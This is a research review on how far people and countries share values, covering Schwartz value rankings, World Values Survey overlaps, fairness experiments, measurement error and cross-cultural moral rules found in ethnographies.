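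Most countries' ratings were close to this ordering. In the general population samples, the correlation between a country's average ratings and the average of the other countries had a mean of 0.92, and ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. The mean correlations for teachers and students were 0.90 and 0.91. Across all three sets, 83 per cent of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.80.

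Two countries that each have a correlation of 0.80 with the common ranking can have a correlation as low as 0.28 with each other if they depart from that ranking in opposite directions. If each has a correlation of 0.92 with the common ranking, their correlation with each other can still be as low as 0.69. Groups with similar rankings can also differ consistently in how much they value particular things. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about security, tradition and conformity, and students more about pleasure, excitement and independence.

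The main exception was Africa, where the mean correlation with the common ranking was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample, people rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African samples seem to share an alternative ranking, since each country's correlation with the others in the region averaged 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. However, in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, people's answers did not clearly separate all ten values, and Schwartz and Bardi think that unreliable data partly explains these samples' poor fit with the common ranking.

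Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects what societies need to teach their members. Groups need cooperation among people who live closely together, so families teach helpfulness, honesty and loyalty early and often. Groups also need members to work and solve problems, and must let them satisfy some of their own desires. Concern for everyone matters most when people have to deal with strangers at school or work, and it might weaken a group in conflict with another. Schwartz and Bardi consider this explanation plausible but say there is no definitive evidence for it.

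Benevolence ranks first almost everywhere, but this is weaker evidence of shared aims than it seems, because benevolence is directed at a person's own family and friends. Two people who both rank it first may be loyal to groups with opposed interests, as when two parents each want the same scholarship for their own child. Universalism, which extends to people outside the group, usually ranks second or third and is better evidence that people want the same outcomes.

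*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand already ranked values in the typical adult order. Because seven-year-olds share this order, careful reflection is very unlikely to have produced it, although adults might still endorse it after reflecting. The study included no African or Asian country, so it cannot show whether children there start with the same ranking.

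### How much depends on a person's country

Countries can have similar average rankings even if the individuals in them disagree widely. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far people's values vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three datasets that measure values differently:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries;
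- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries;
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that a person's country accounted for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variance among individuals on average. If the answers follow bell-shaped curves, a share of 2 per cent means that two countries picked at random typically differ by a d of about 0.2 and overlap by 92 per cent, while a share of 12 per cent means that they typically differ by a d of about 0.5 and overlap by 79 per cent.

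Fischer and Schwartz found that people everywhere largely agreed that values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important. If culture determined people's values, they would largely agree with their fellow citizens and disagree with foreigners. Of the values examined, only conformity showed signs of this pattern, and it was also the value that set the African samples apart.

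Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two habits of answering as explanations for their results. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, so that a strict person in a strict country says they are only average in strictness, which would hide a real difference between countries. People in some countries may also give higher ratings than people elsewhere, whatever the question.

### Overlap on single questions

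Hanel and colleagues made the broadest comparison of overlaps, using answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. Ten of their 22 variables were Schwartz's values, and the others included trust, political position, and judgments about whether conduct such as abortion, stealing or wife-beating can be justified. They compared every pair of countries, religions, income groups, education levels and age groups, and also compared men with women. The table gives the percentage of common responses, averaged over the 22 variables, and the lowest percentage for any pair of groups.

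| Grouping | Average | Lowest | Where the lowest occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84 | 6 | Sexual and personal morality, between Pakistan and the most permissive country |
| Religions | 91 | 66 | Violence, between Evangelicals and Hindus |
| Income groups | 96 | 79 | Left–right position, between the second-lowest and highest incomes |
| Levels of education | 96 | 74 | Sexual and personal morality, between the least and most educated |
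| Age groups | 96 | 65 | Stimulation, between the oldest and youngest |
| Men and women | 97 | 90 | Stimulation |

The average for comparisons between countries was 84 per cent. The average for all six groupings was 93 per cent, but it is a poor measure of how alike countries are, because it gives each grouping equal weight and four of them have averages of 96 or 97 per cent. Those four groupings also pool people from all 60 countries, which widens the spread of answers inside each group and so makes any gap between two groups look smaller.

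Some countries differ far more than this average suggests. On sexual and personal morality, respondents judged seven kinds of behaviour, including abortion and homosexuality, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median score in Pakistan was 1.14, equivalent to giving six of the behaviours a 1 and the other a 2. In the Netherlands and Sweden, the median was 7.14. Pakistan had only 6 per cent of its responses in common with the most permissive country. On violence, Rwanda and Sweden had 28 per cent in common, although the average Rwandan still rated violence as closer to unjustifiable than to justifiable.

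Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met Hanel and colleagues' demanding test for two groups being more different than similar, and all 274 were between countries. They found similar results in a separate survey of 54,082 people in 29 European countries.

In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) used the survey's seventh wave to calculate how much of the variance in answers to 243 questions lay between countries. Their main analysis covered 87,882 people in 59 countries. Independent judges sorted questions into subjects, and the average shares below show which subjects divide countries most. The last column converts each share into the overlap between a typical pair of countries, again assuming bell-shaped curves.

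| Subject | Share of variance between countries | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 64% |
| Religion | 26% | 68% |
| Migration | 17% | 75% |
| Corruption | 17% | 75% |
| Economy | 13% | 78% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 82% |

Not all of these subjects concern values. For example, people in two countries can report different amounts of corruption but dislike it equally. But which country people live in matters more for sexuality and religion than for Schwartz's ten values. The importance of family varied extremely little from country to country, although here too people have their own families in mind. Even on the most divisive subjects, differences between countries accounted for less than half of the variance.

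The choice of countries affects such results. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, for a total of 147,260 people in 88 countries, the new shares of variance correlated at only 0.60 with the original ones. The added countries were mostly Western, so how divisive a subject appears depends partly on how many Western countries a survey includes.

### One value, different applications

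People who rank abstract values alike can disagree about particular conduct partly because an abstract value leaves open what counts as acting on it. To study the examples people have in mind, or value "instantiations", Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, to describe situations in which certain values were important, who was involved and what they did. Each person considered four of the study's 23 values. For protecting the environment, some British participants wrote only "recycling". The researchers had expected water conservation to come to mind more readily in north-eastern Brazil, where water is scarce.

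People in the three countries differed in several of the behaviours they mentioned, although people within each country also varied a great deal. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the values they exemplified, even when only people in another country had mentioned those behaviours. People in the different countries seem to have understood the values in much the same way but thought of different examples. If two people differ only in that one thinks of recycling and the other of saving water, they can agree about both once someone mentions them.

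People can also disagree about what a value requires, which is a more serious difference than choosing different examples of it. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turks valued equality as much as people in other European countries did but supported gender equality less. Within Turkey, people who placed more importance on equality were slightly less likely to support gender equality, whereas in most of the other countries they were more likely to. Two people can therefore disagree about who should be equal, and in what, but give the same answer on a questionnaire that asks only about "equality".

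### Whole patterns of answers

Two countries can overlap by 84 per cent on a typical question even though their citizens are easy to tell apart using many questions at once. Liew and colleagues' computer model, described earlier and trained on the same wave of the World Values Survey, could usually identify which of two countries a respondent came from because it combined many answers. Hanel and colleagues found an average d of 0.39 between countries on single variables. By a rough calculation, ten independent questions with that d would produce a combined distance of 1.23 standard deviations and an overlap of 54 per cent, and the best possible guess of a respondent's country would be right 73 per cent of the time. Liew and colleagues' model achieved the same accuracy for the United States and Japan with the ten questions on Schwartz's values. With 189 independent questions, the overlap would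 be below 1 per cent. Real answers are correlated, so extra questions add less information than this, but most people's countries can still be identified from all their answers even if very few people are unusual on any single question.

Answers to the ten value questions also suggest how the United States, Japan and China differ. The wish to be rich most distinguished Chinese respondents, who endorsed it more strongly, from both Americans and Japanese. Americans were more likely than Japanese to identify with someone who wants to have a good time or to care for the environment, and less likely to identify with someone who wants to do good for society. Japan and China were easier to tell apart than either was from the United States, although researchers often treat them as parts of a single East Asian culture.

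When the model used up to 189 questions, religion could outweigh almost everything else. The model placed China closer to Spain and Sweden than to Malaysia, even though nearly a quarter of Malaysia's population is ethnically Chinese. Liew and colleagues suggest that this is because China is unusually secular and Malaysia is highly religious. With fewer questions about religion in the survey, the two countries might have been much closer.

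### American parties on a world scale

Political parties differ from countries in that people join or support them partly because of their opinions. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* (Garcia-Rada and Norton, 2020) compared the gap between Democrats and Republicans with the gaps between countries, using a 2013 survey of 37,653 people in 39 countries. The survey asked whether eight kinds of conduct were morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. For each kind of conduct, Garcia-Rada and Norton calculated the overlap between the two American parties and between every pair of countries.

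The parties' overlap averaged 81 per cent. It was 93 per cent for both alcohol and contraception, but 75 per cent for homosexuality, 72 per cent for premarital sex and 66 per cent for abortion. Even on abortion, if the parties were equally large, an observer who knew someone's answer could correctly guess which party they supported only 67 per cent of the time. On an average issue, 70 per cent of country pairs overlapped less than the parties did.

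An overlap has to be compared with others on the same issue. The parties overlapped by 85 per cent on extramarital affairs and 66 per cent on abortion, yet they were more alike than only 40 per cent of country pairs on affairs and 42 per cent on abortion. Most countries gave such similar answers about affairs that an overlap of 85 per cent was slightly low for a pair of countries.

Garcia-Rada and Norton considered whether the parties looked similar because American opinion on the eight moral issues is often near the middle of the world range. They therefore repeated the comparison with a 2015 survey about free speech, which covered 40,786 people in 38 countries. The parties were close on this subject too. They overlapped by 92 per cent on average, and on an average question their overlap was larger than that of 79 per cent of country pairs.

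It is easy for the two parties to be more alike than most pairs of countries, because many of those pairs have very different religions, laws and incomes. The comparison is also a poor guide to how much the parties' differences matter. Two countries that disagree about abortion can each keep their own law, but Democrats and Republicans in the same state have to live under one. Both surveys are more than a decade old, so they cannot show how far apart the parties are now.

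### Change since 1981

Countries' values have on the whole moved apart over the past four decades. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for each question, and measured how spread out the averages were in each wave. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

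Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation of country averages rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia, and 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children. The other three questions with the most divergence were about divorce, suicide and abortion.

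Sometimes countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent when the survey first reached Australia to 18 per cent in the most recent survey. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent over the equivalent period. In other cases, countries moved the same way at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The wider gap could be temporary, if Hong Kong is moving more slowly toward the same level of acceptance as Canada, or lasting, if it is moving toward a different level. Data on the gap alone cannot show which is the case.

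Part of the increase could have come from changes in which countries took part, since the early waves covered far fewer. So Jackson and Medvedev looked separately at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. For each question, they measured how far each country's average was from the world median. Even among these countries, the distance grew between the 1990s and the 2000s, though only by about a hundredth of the scale on average. It did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

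These findings are compatible with the large overlaps that Hanel and colleagues found. A typical country can drift a hundredth of the scale further from the world median and still share most of its responses with other countries, while a few subjects become much more divisive. The questions on which countries moved apart fastest are mainly about personal and sexual morality, where Hanel and colleagues also found the least overlap. Only some of the 40 questions concern values that people might hold for their own sake, and others concern matters such as confidence in churches, so the findings do not show that countries' rankings of Schwartz's ten values have diverged.

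Much of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more tolerant of personal choices, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale that can be read roughly like a correlation. Wealth was a stronger predictor throughout, at 0.59 in the seventh wave, but growing richer did not have the same effect everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that rising wealth may have encouraged tolerance in the West and led some other countries to affirm their own traditions, though they say the causes need more research.

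Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in agreement within countries, as citizens came to disagree more in some and less in others. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to be further from the world median. In Sweden and Norway, for example, people came to agree on accepting divorce and abortion, while in China and Ghana they came to agree on different values. In countries with more internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa, opposing views can produce an average close to the world's, even if few citizens hold the average view.

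## How much do two individuals agree, and can their answers be trusted?

Two people from the same country differ in their preferences almost as much as two people drawn from many countries. Any two people usually share a few broad priorities, such as putting kindness above power, but this makes their ratings only weakly similar. Random error in their answers makes individuals look less alike than they are and countries look more alike.

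### Differences among compatriots

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk, trust, altruism and reciprocity (the tendency to repay good or bad treatment in kind). To measure altruism, interviewers asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate from an unexpected 1,000 euros. To measure positive reciprocity, interviewers asked people how willing they were to return a favour, and which of six presents, worth 5 to 30 euros, they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. The researchers adjusted the sums to incomes in each country.

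A person's country accounted for 13.5 per cent of the variance in patience, 12.3 per cent in altruism and 12.0 per cent in positive reciprocity, but only 7.0 per cent in negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfair treatment or take revenge for it. The rest of the variance was among people in the same country. If altruism follows a bell-shaped curve, two people from the same country differ by 1.06 standard deviations on average, and two people drawn from the whole sample by 1.13. Still, 80 per cent of all pairs of countries differed significantly in average altruism.

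Altruism and reciprocity are closer to intrinsic values than patience is, though someone may return favours only in the hope of receiving more. Views about fairness are closer still. For *Fairness Across the World* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues gave about 65,000 people in 60 countries a real decision about two workers who had done a job online. One worker was due to receive 6 dollars and the other nothing. Each participant could leave the payments alone, change them to 4.50 and 1.50, or split the money equally. Some participants knew that a lottery had picked the better-paid worker, and others knew that this worker had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery had decided, but half of any money taken from the winner would be lost.

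These participants met two of Rawls's conditions for considered judgments, because they had nothing to gain or lose and knew how the inequality had arisen. They still disagreed. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three views. Egalitarians split the money equally whatever the source of the inequality, meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck, and libertarians accept both kinds. Each participant made only one decision, so the researchers inferred how common each view was by comparing groups. Suppose 70 per cent of people leave some inequality when it reflects performance, and 40 per cent when it reflects luck. Then 30 per cent are egalitarians, 40 per cent are libertarians, and the rest are meritocrats. The method assumes that nobody accepts inequality due to luck but rejects inequality due to performance.

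The United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study's 2026 publication, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. In Norway, most fifth-graders are egalitarians, but from seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats.

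On average, though, people across the world accepted more inequality when it reflected performance instead of luck. Almås and colleagues scored each decision from 0 for an equal split to 1 for leaving the winner with everything. The average score was 0.26 higher when the inequality reflected performance, but only 0.05 higher when redistribution wasted money.

*A global geography of justice*, a newspaper article in Il Sole 24 Ore, puts the worldwide shares at about 50 per cent meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians. The figure for libertarians looks too low, because the article also reports an average score of 0.366 after a lottery. No decision can score more than 1, so at least 36.6 per cent of participants must have left some inequality.

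Another experiment found views more evenly divided. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reports that 38.7 per cent of respondents wanted to redistribute only initial opportunities, 35.2 per cent wanted no redistribution, and the remaining 26.1 per cent were egalitarians. Two of these respondents drawn at random would hold the same view 34 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the three views were equally common.

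People with different views can still make the same choice. Meritocrats side with egalitarians when inequality comes from a lottery, and with libertarians when it comes from performance. If the three views in Almås and colleagues' experiment were as common as in the policy brief, there would be a 54 per cent chance that two people agreed on whether to leave any inequality after a lottery, and a 61 per cent chance when the inequality came from performance.

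Americans' answers to the World Values Survey also vary. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train language models to reflect the values of different populations, calculated the entropy of the answers to each question, the measure of uncertainty that Jensen-Shannon divergence uses. Nearly half of the questions had an entropy above 1.0. The study probably used natural logarithms instead of bits, because its example of almost evenly spread answers has an entropy of 1.09, and three equally common answers would give 1.10 in natural logarithms. On that scale, a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent has an entropy of 1.03, and two people chosen at random would agree 38 per cent of the time.

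Two people can still agree fairly often when entropy is high. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the same point on a ten-point scale and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The entropy is 1.27, but two people agree half the time. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, entropy ignores how far apart the answers are. Zhu and colleagues found that, for some subjects, a person's religion, income or occupation predicted their answers better than their country did.

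### Why strangers' ratings resemble each other

Researchers can compare two people by correlating their ratings of the same list of values. Two strangers' ratings tend to correlate positively because each person's ratings tend to resemble the average. In this invented example, Anna and Omar rate four values on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
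| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Anna | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Omar | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Anna's and Omar's ratings have a correlation of 0.48. Yet Anna differs from the average only in caring more about benevolence and tradition, and Omar only in caring more about self-direction and power. To measure a pair's distinctive similarity, researchers subtract the average rating of each value from each person's rating and correlate the differences. Anna's differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and Omar's are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so their correlation is −1.

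Real data can show how much similarity comes from the average profile alone. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, asked 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia how much they resembled the people in 57 short descriptions, and used the answers to score Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 6. The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough estimate:

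expected correlation between strangers ≈ A / (A + B)

Here A is the variance of the ten average ratings, which is large if people in general rate some values much higher than others. B is the variance, across the ten values, of a typical person's departures from those averages. For the Americans, A is 0.32 and B is about 0.85, so the expected correlation between two people is 0.28. It is 0.23 for Malaysians and 0.16 for Chinese respondents. These estimates assume that a person's departures on different values are unrelated. If people who rate one value unusually highly tend to do the same for others, the expected correlations are somewhat higher. For the Americans, an average correlation of 0.3 between departures would raise the expected correlation between two people to about 0.35.

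Much of the Americans' similarity comes from one value, power. Their average rating for power was 2.99, while their averages for the other nine values ranged from 4.08 to 5.06. Without power, the expected correlation falls from 0.28 to 0.12. The correlation therefore depends on which values the questionnaire includes, and a researcher could raise it by adding more values that almost everyone rates low.

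Country averages are much more alike than individuals are. The American and Chinese averages correlate at 0.95, but the expected correlation between one American and one Chinese respondent is only 0.20. That is slightly higher than the expected correlation between two Chinese respondents, because Americans' ratings follow the shared pattern more strongly.

Similarity that comes from the average profile is still real agreement. If nearly everyone puts kindness above power, they share that priority. Researchers should subtract the average to test whether friends or spouses are more alike than strangers, but not to measure how much people in general agree, because that would remove the agreement they want to measure.

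### A person's agreement with themselves

If people answer the same question differently on two occasions, two people with identical values will also sometimes give different answers. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes/no question but reports the opposite 10 per cent of the time, through haste or misreading. Each person would give the same answer twice 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two people who shared a view would match equally often. Measured agreement therefore could not exceed 82 per cent, even if everyone held the same view. Two people with opposite views would match 18 per cent of the time. If pairs in a survey matched 66 per cent of the time, 75 per cent of pairs would really share a view.

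Researchers estimate this kind of error by asking people the same question again later and correlating the answers. Falk and colleagues report that retest correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 are typical for single questions like theirs. If Americans' departures from the average profile had a retest correlation of 0.55, one person's ratings on two occasions would correlate at about 0.67. Correcting for this error would raise the expected correlation between strangers from 0.28 to 0.41. The right correction is probably smaller, because Elster and colleagues combined several questions for each value, which reduces random error.

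Random error has the opposite effect on comparisons between groups, making them overlap more, because it spreads out the answers within each group without changing their averages. The typical d of 0.39 between countries in the World Values Survey gives an overlap of about 84 per cent. If the answers had a retest correlation of 0.55, d would be 0.53 without the error and the overlap would be 79 per cent.

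Correcting for error raises the between-country share of variance for the same reason. With retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, the share for altruism would be about 20 to 25 per cent instead of 12. Falk and colleagues considered a lower correlation of 0.33, which would roughly triple the shares. Most of the variance would still lie within countries.

A low retest correlation may also mean that some people changed their minds. Treating those changes as measurement error would overstate how much people agree at any one time. A high retest correlation doesn't show that people have reflected, since they can repeat a truism for years without examining it.

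### Habits of answering and the wish to look good

Some people use the top of a rating scale freely, while others avoid it. If one person rates three values 6, 5 and 4 and another rates them 5, 4 and 3, they give no value the same rating, although they rank the values in the same order. Such differences make two people appear to agree less, and a shared habit of rating everything highly makes them appear to agree more.

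Researchers often deal with this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, which would make these two people's ratings identical. One reason to focus on relative importance, according to Elster and colleagues, is that behaviour probably depends on which values a person puts ahead of others. But if one of the two people really did care more about all three values, the adjustment would hide that difference.

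When people claim values they expect others to admire, their answers become more alike, which raises the apparent overlap. Elster and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence of this in people's ratings of their own values. Falk and colleagues guarded against empty claims by testing many possible questions before their survey and keeping the ones that best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

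### Questions that people understand differently

Falk and colleagues had their questions translated into each language and back, and tested them in 22 countries. In one question, they asked how willing people were to punish unfair behaviour, without specifying who had been treated unfairly. This confused some respondents, so the researchers split it into separate questions about unfairness to the respondent and unfairness to someone else.

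Questions that seem to measure the same thing can also give different results, so a comparison of countries on altruism may depend on the survey used. The World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone who wants to do good for society. Across 35 countries, average answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with Falk and colleagues' measure of altruism. Two questions about trust agreed better, with a correlation of 0.49 across 60 countries.

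Careful translation cannot remove every difference in meaning. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, a researcher on the fairness experiment, points out that some cultures have no notion of luck and see a meaning in every event. Participants there may not have seen a lottery as arbitrary. Such differences make overlap look smaller when people with the same values understand a question differently, and larger when people give the same answer but mean different things by it.

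Abstract words can cause the same problem. Hanel and colleagues studied how people in Brazil, India and Britain exemplify values, and looked for examples that at least half of a country's respondents had given for a value. They found seven in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India, where many of the written answers were hard to interpret. So even people from the same country usually thought of different behaviour when they saw the same word. Some Brazilians took social power to mean social responsibility, and many described wealth in terms of a good family life, so a Brazilian and a Briton who both rate wealth highly may want quite different things.

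People agreed more about what the words mean. Students in Brazil and Britain matched descriptions of conduct to values. The intended value was the clear favourite in both countries for 86 of the 137 descriptions that both groups saw.

Some descriptions, however, divided the two groups. For example, 84 per cent of the Brazilians matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83 per cent of the British students matched it to freedom. If a Brazilian rated self-discipline highly and a Briton rated freedom highly because both valued living their own lives, their ratings would make them look more different than they are.

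Americans also disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to judge which of Schwartz's values appeared in social media posts. Agreement was low across the 5,211 posts. For example, one post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it found concern for others in it, and nobody found tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

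The researchers trained a computer model to predict each person's judgments after seeing a few of them. The model matched people's judgments better than other people or the majority verdict did. It could hardly have done so unless individuals read the posts in consistent ways of their own, so the disagreement was not just carelessness. If people differ as much in how they apply the names of values to their own lives, two people can give a value the same rating but mean different things by it, or rate it differently even though they agree.

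### What people think others value

Elster and colleagues also asked people how well the same descriptions fitted "most other people". Americans ranked benevolence first for themselves but fifth for others, and rated power at 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others. Respondents in China and Malaysia also thought others cared more about power than they themselves did, but Malaysians rated benevolence almost equally for themselves and others.

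Americans' descriptions of other people poorly matched their descriptions of themselves. The average profile they gave others correlated only 0.56 with their own average profile. Americans' own average profile correlated 0.95 with that of the Chinese respondents.

People may notice their own kind acts more than those of strangers, and remember the bad things strangers do better than the good. Elster and colleagues found that the bias was stronger when Israeli students judged people at their university than when they judged people in their own department. They also cite research in which people judged the values of friends and relatives quite accurately.

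*The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) reports similar misjudgments in four studies with 1,763 participants in Brazil, Germany and Britain. In one study, 210 German students rated from 1 to 6 how important each value was to themselves, their families and their country.

| Value | Self | Family | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.16 | 4.17 |
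| Universalism | 5.43 | 5.06 | 4.09 |
| Achievement | 4.60 | 4.41 | 5.38 |
| Power | 2.94 | 2.93 | 4.94 |

Students may actually differ from other Germans, so these figures alone cannot show that the students were wrong. But the research also compared people's beliefs about their fellow citizens' values with how people in the same city or country rated their own. Participants underestimated how much others cared about the most important values and overestimated how much others cared about the least important ones.

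These comparisons treat what people say about their own values as true. If everyone exaggerated their own kindness, people's low opinion of strangers could be partly correct. Evidence that people judge their friends accurately doesn't rule this out, because researchers usually test those judgments against what the friends say about themselves. But the ratings can't all be accurate, because the average American claims to care about power a whole point less than most other people do. People must be flattering themselves, misjudging strangers, or both, and to the extent that they misjudge strangers, they have more in common with strangers than they think.

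## Do people who disagree about right and wrong differ in values or in beliefs?

People who disagree about right and wrong often differ in both values and beliefs, and nobody has measured how much of their disagreement comes from each. Anthropologists' records show that people all over the world praise the same few rules, such as helping relatives and returning favours, though they probably don't rank them in the same order. Researchers have found groups that seem to judge the same act differently while agreeing about the facts, but critics have offered other explanations for the best-known cases.

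### The shared-facts test

We can test whether a moral disagreement is about values by asking whether it would survive if both sides had the same facts and made no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions that human inquirers could hope for. Those conditions also exclude self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and, on some accounts, too little systematic reflection.

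Suppose Nora and Paul are voting on a law that would let doctors end the lives of terminally ill patients who ask for it. Both expect 100 patients a year to use the law, and both worry that some would ask only because their relatives had pressured them. Nora expects 20 such cases and Paul expects 2. Evidence from places with similar laws could show whose prediction is closer to the truth.

Nora and Paul also differ in the weight they give to life and to choice. Nora thinks one death under pressure is as bad as turning away 30 patients who have freely chosen to die, while Paul puts the number at 10. Each supports the law if the number of free choices exceeds the number of deaths under pressure multiplied by this weight. Nora compares 80 free choices with 600 (20 deaths × 30) and votes against, while Paul compares 98 with 20 (2 deaths × 10) and votes in favour. The table shows how they would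 vote if they agreed on the number of deaths under pressure.

| Deaths under pressure | Free choices | Deaths × Nora's weight | Deaths × Paul's weight | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 60 | 20 | Both in favour |
| 5 | 95 | 150 | 50 | Nora against, Paul in favour |
| 20 | 80 | 600 | 200 | Both against |

Once Nora and Paul both knew the true number, they would still disagree if it were between about 3 and 9, but not if it were lower or higher. Two people who vote alike once they share the facts may therefore still have different values. To compare their values, a researcher would have to ask how each would vote if the number were 2, 5 or 20, rather than only tell them the true number.

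Some voters would give the same answer however many patients came under pressure. A person who thinks doctors must never intentionally end a life would oppose the law even if no patient did. That looks like a difference in values, unless the person holds the rule only because they believe God commands it.

Some disputes that seem to be about facts are about values. In the debate over abortion, both sides may agree that killing a person is wrong and disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that people's use of the word "person" already depends on their moral views, so the dispute is not a factual one. He makes the same point about "human". The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. His reason was that Jews denied the divinity of Christ, not a false belief about their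 bodies or minds that a scientist could have corrected.

The opposite mistake is to see a difference in values where people are judging different situations. For example, polygamy may have good effects in one society and bad effects in another, so people in the two societies could reach opposite verdicts about it from the same principle.

### Rules that people praise around the world

If people everywhere accepted the same basic rules, their disagreements would have to come from their beliefs or from how they apply and rank the rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people in every society will approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed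 resources fairly, and respecting property.

The researchers used an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how people live. They chose 60 societies for which the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and where at least one anthropologist had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They searched for passages about ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs. Two researchers read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know what the theory predicted, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes differed in 13 per cent of decisions, and the three coders discussed these until they agreed.

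In 961 of the 962 observations, people regarded the conduct as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Even there, seven other paragraphs recorded approval of respecting property. The coding made approval somewhat easy to find, since the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with keeping or breaking each rule, such as "birthright" and "bandit" for property. The software then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that were on each list. The researchers used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which percentages meant that a rule was present. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

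| Rule | By hand, 60 societies | By machine, the same 60 | By machine, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect property | 90 | 85 | 78 |
| Help your family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Help your group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Return favours and injuries | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Defer to superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Be brave (by machine: brave or generous) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 15 | 58 | 47 |

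The anthropologists had not set out to record these seven rules, so a gap in the hand-coded results does not mean that a society rejects the rule. Curry and colleagues tended to find more of the rules in societies for which they had more paragraphs of text. Fairness scored low partly because they counted dividing resources only when it settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise of sharing.

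The machine results are much weaker evidence. The program marked 579 of 2,436 paragraphs as being about duties to family, but human coders had found such duties in only 138, and the program marked 110 of those. It classified about 80 per cent of the paragraphs correctly, whereas always answering "no" would have been correct for 94 per cent. Counting words also cannot separate praise from blame, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. Their study adds evidence that anthropologists wrote about these subjects in most societies, but the evidence of approval comes from the paragraphs that human coders read.

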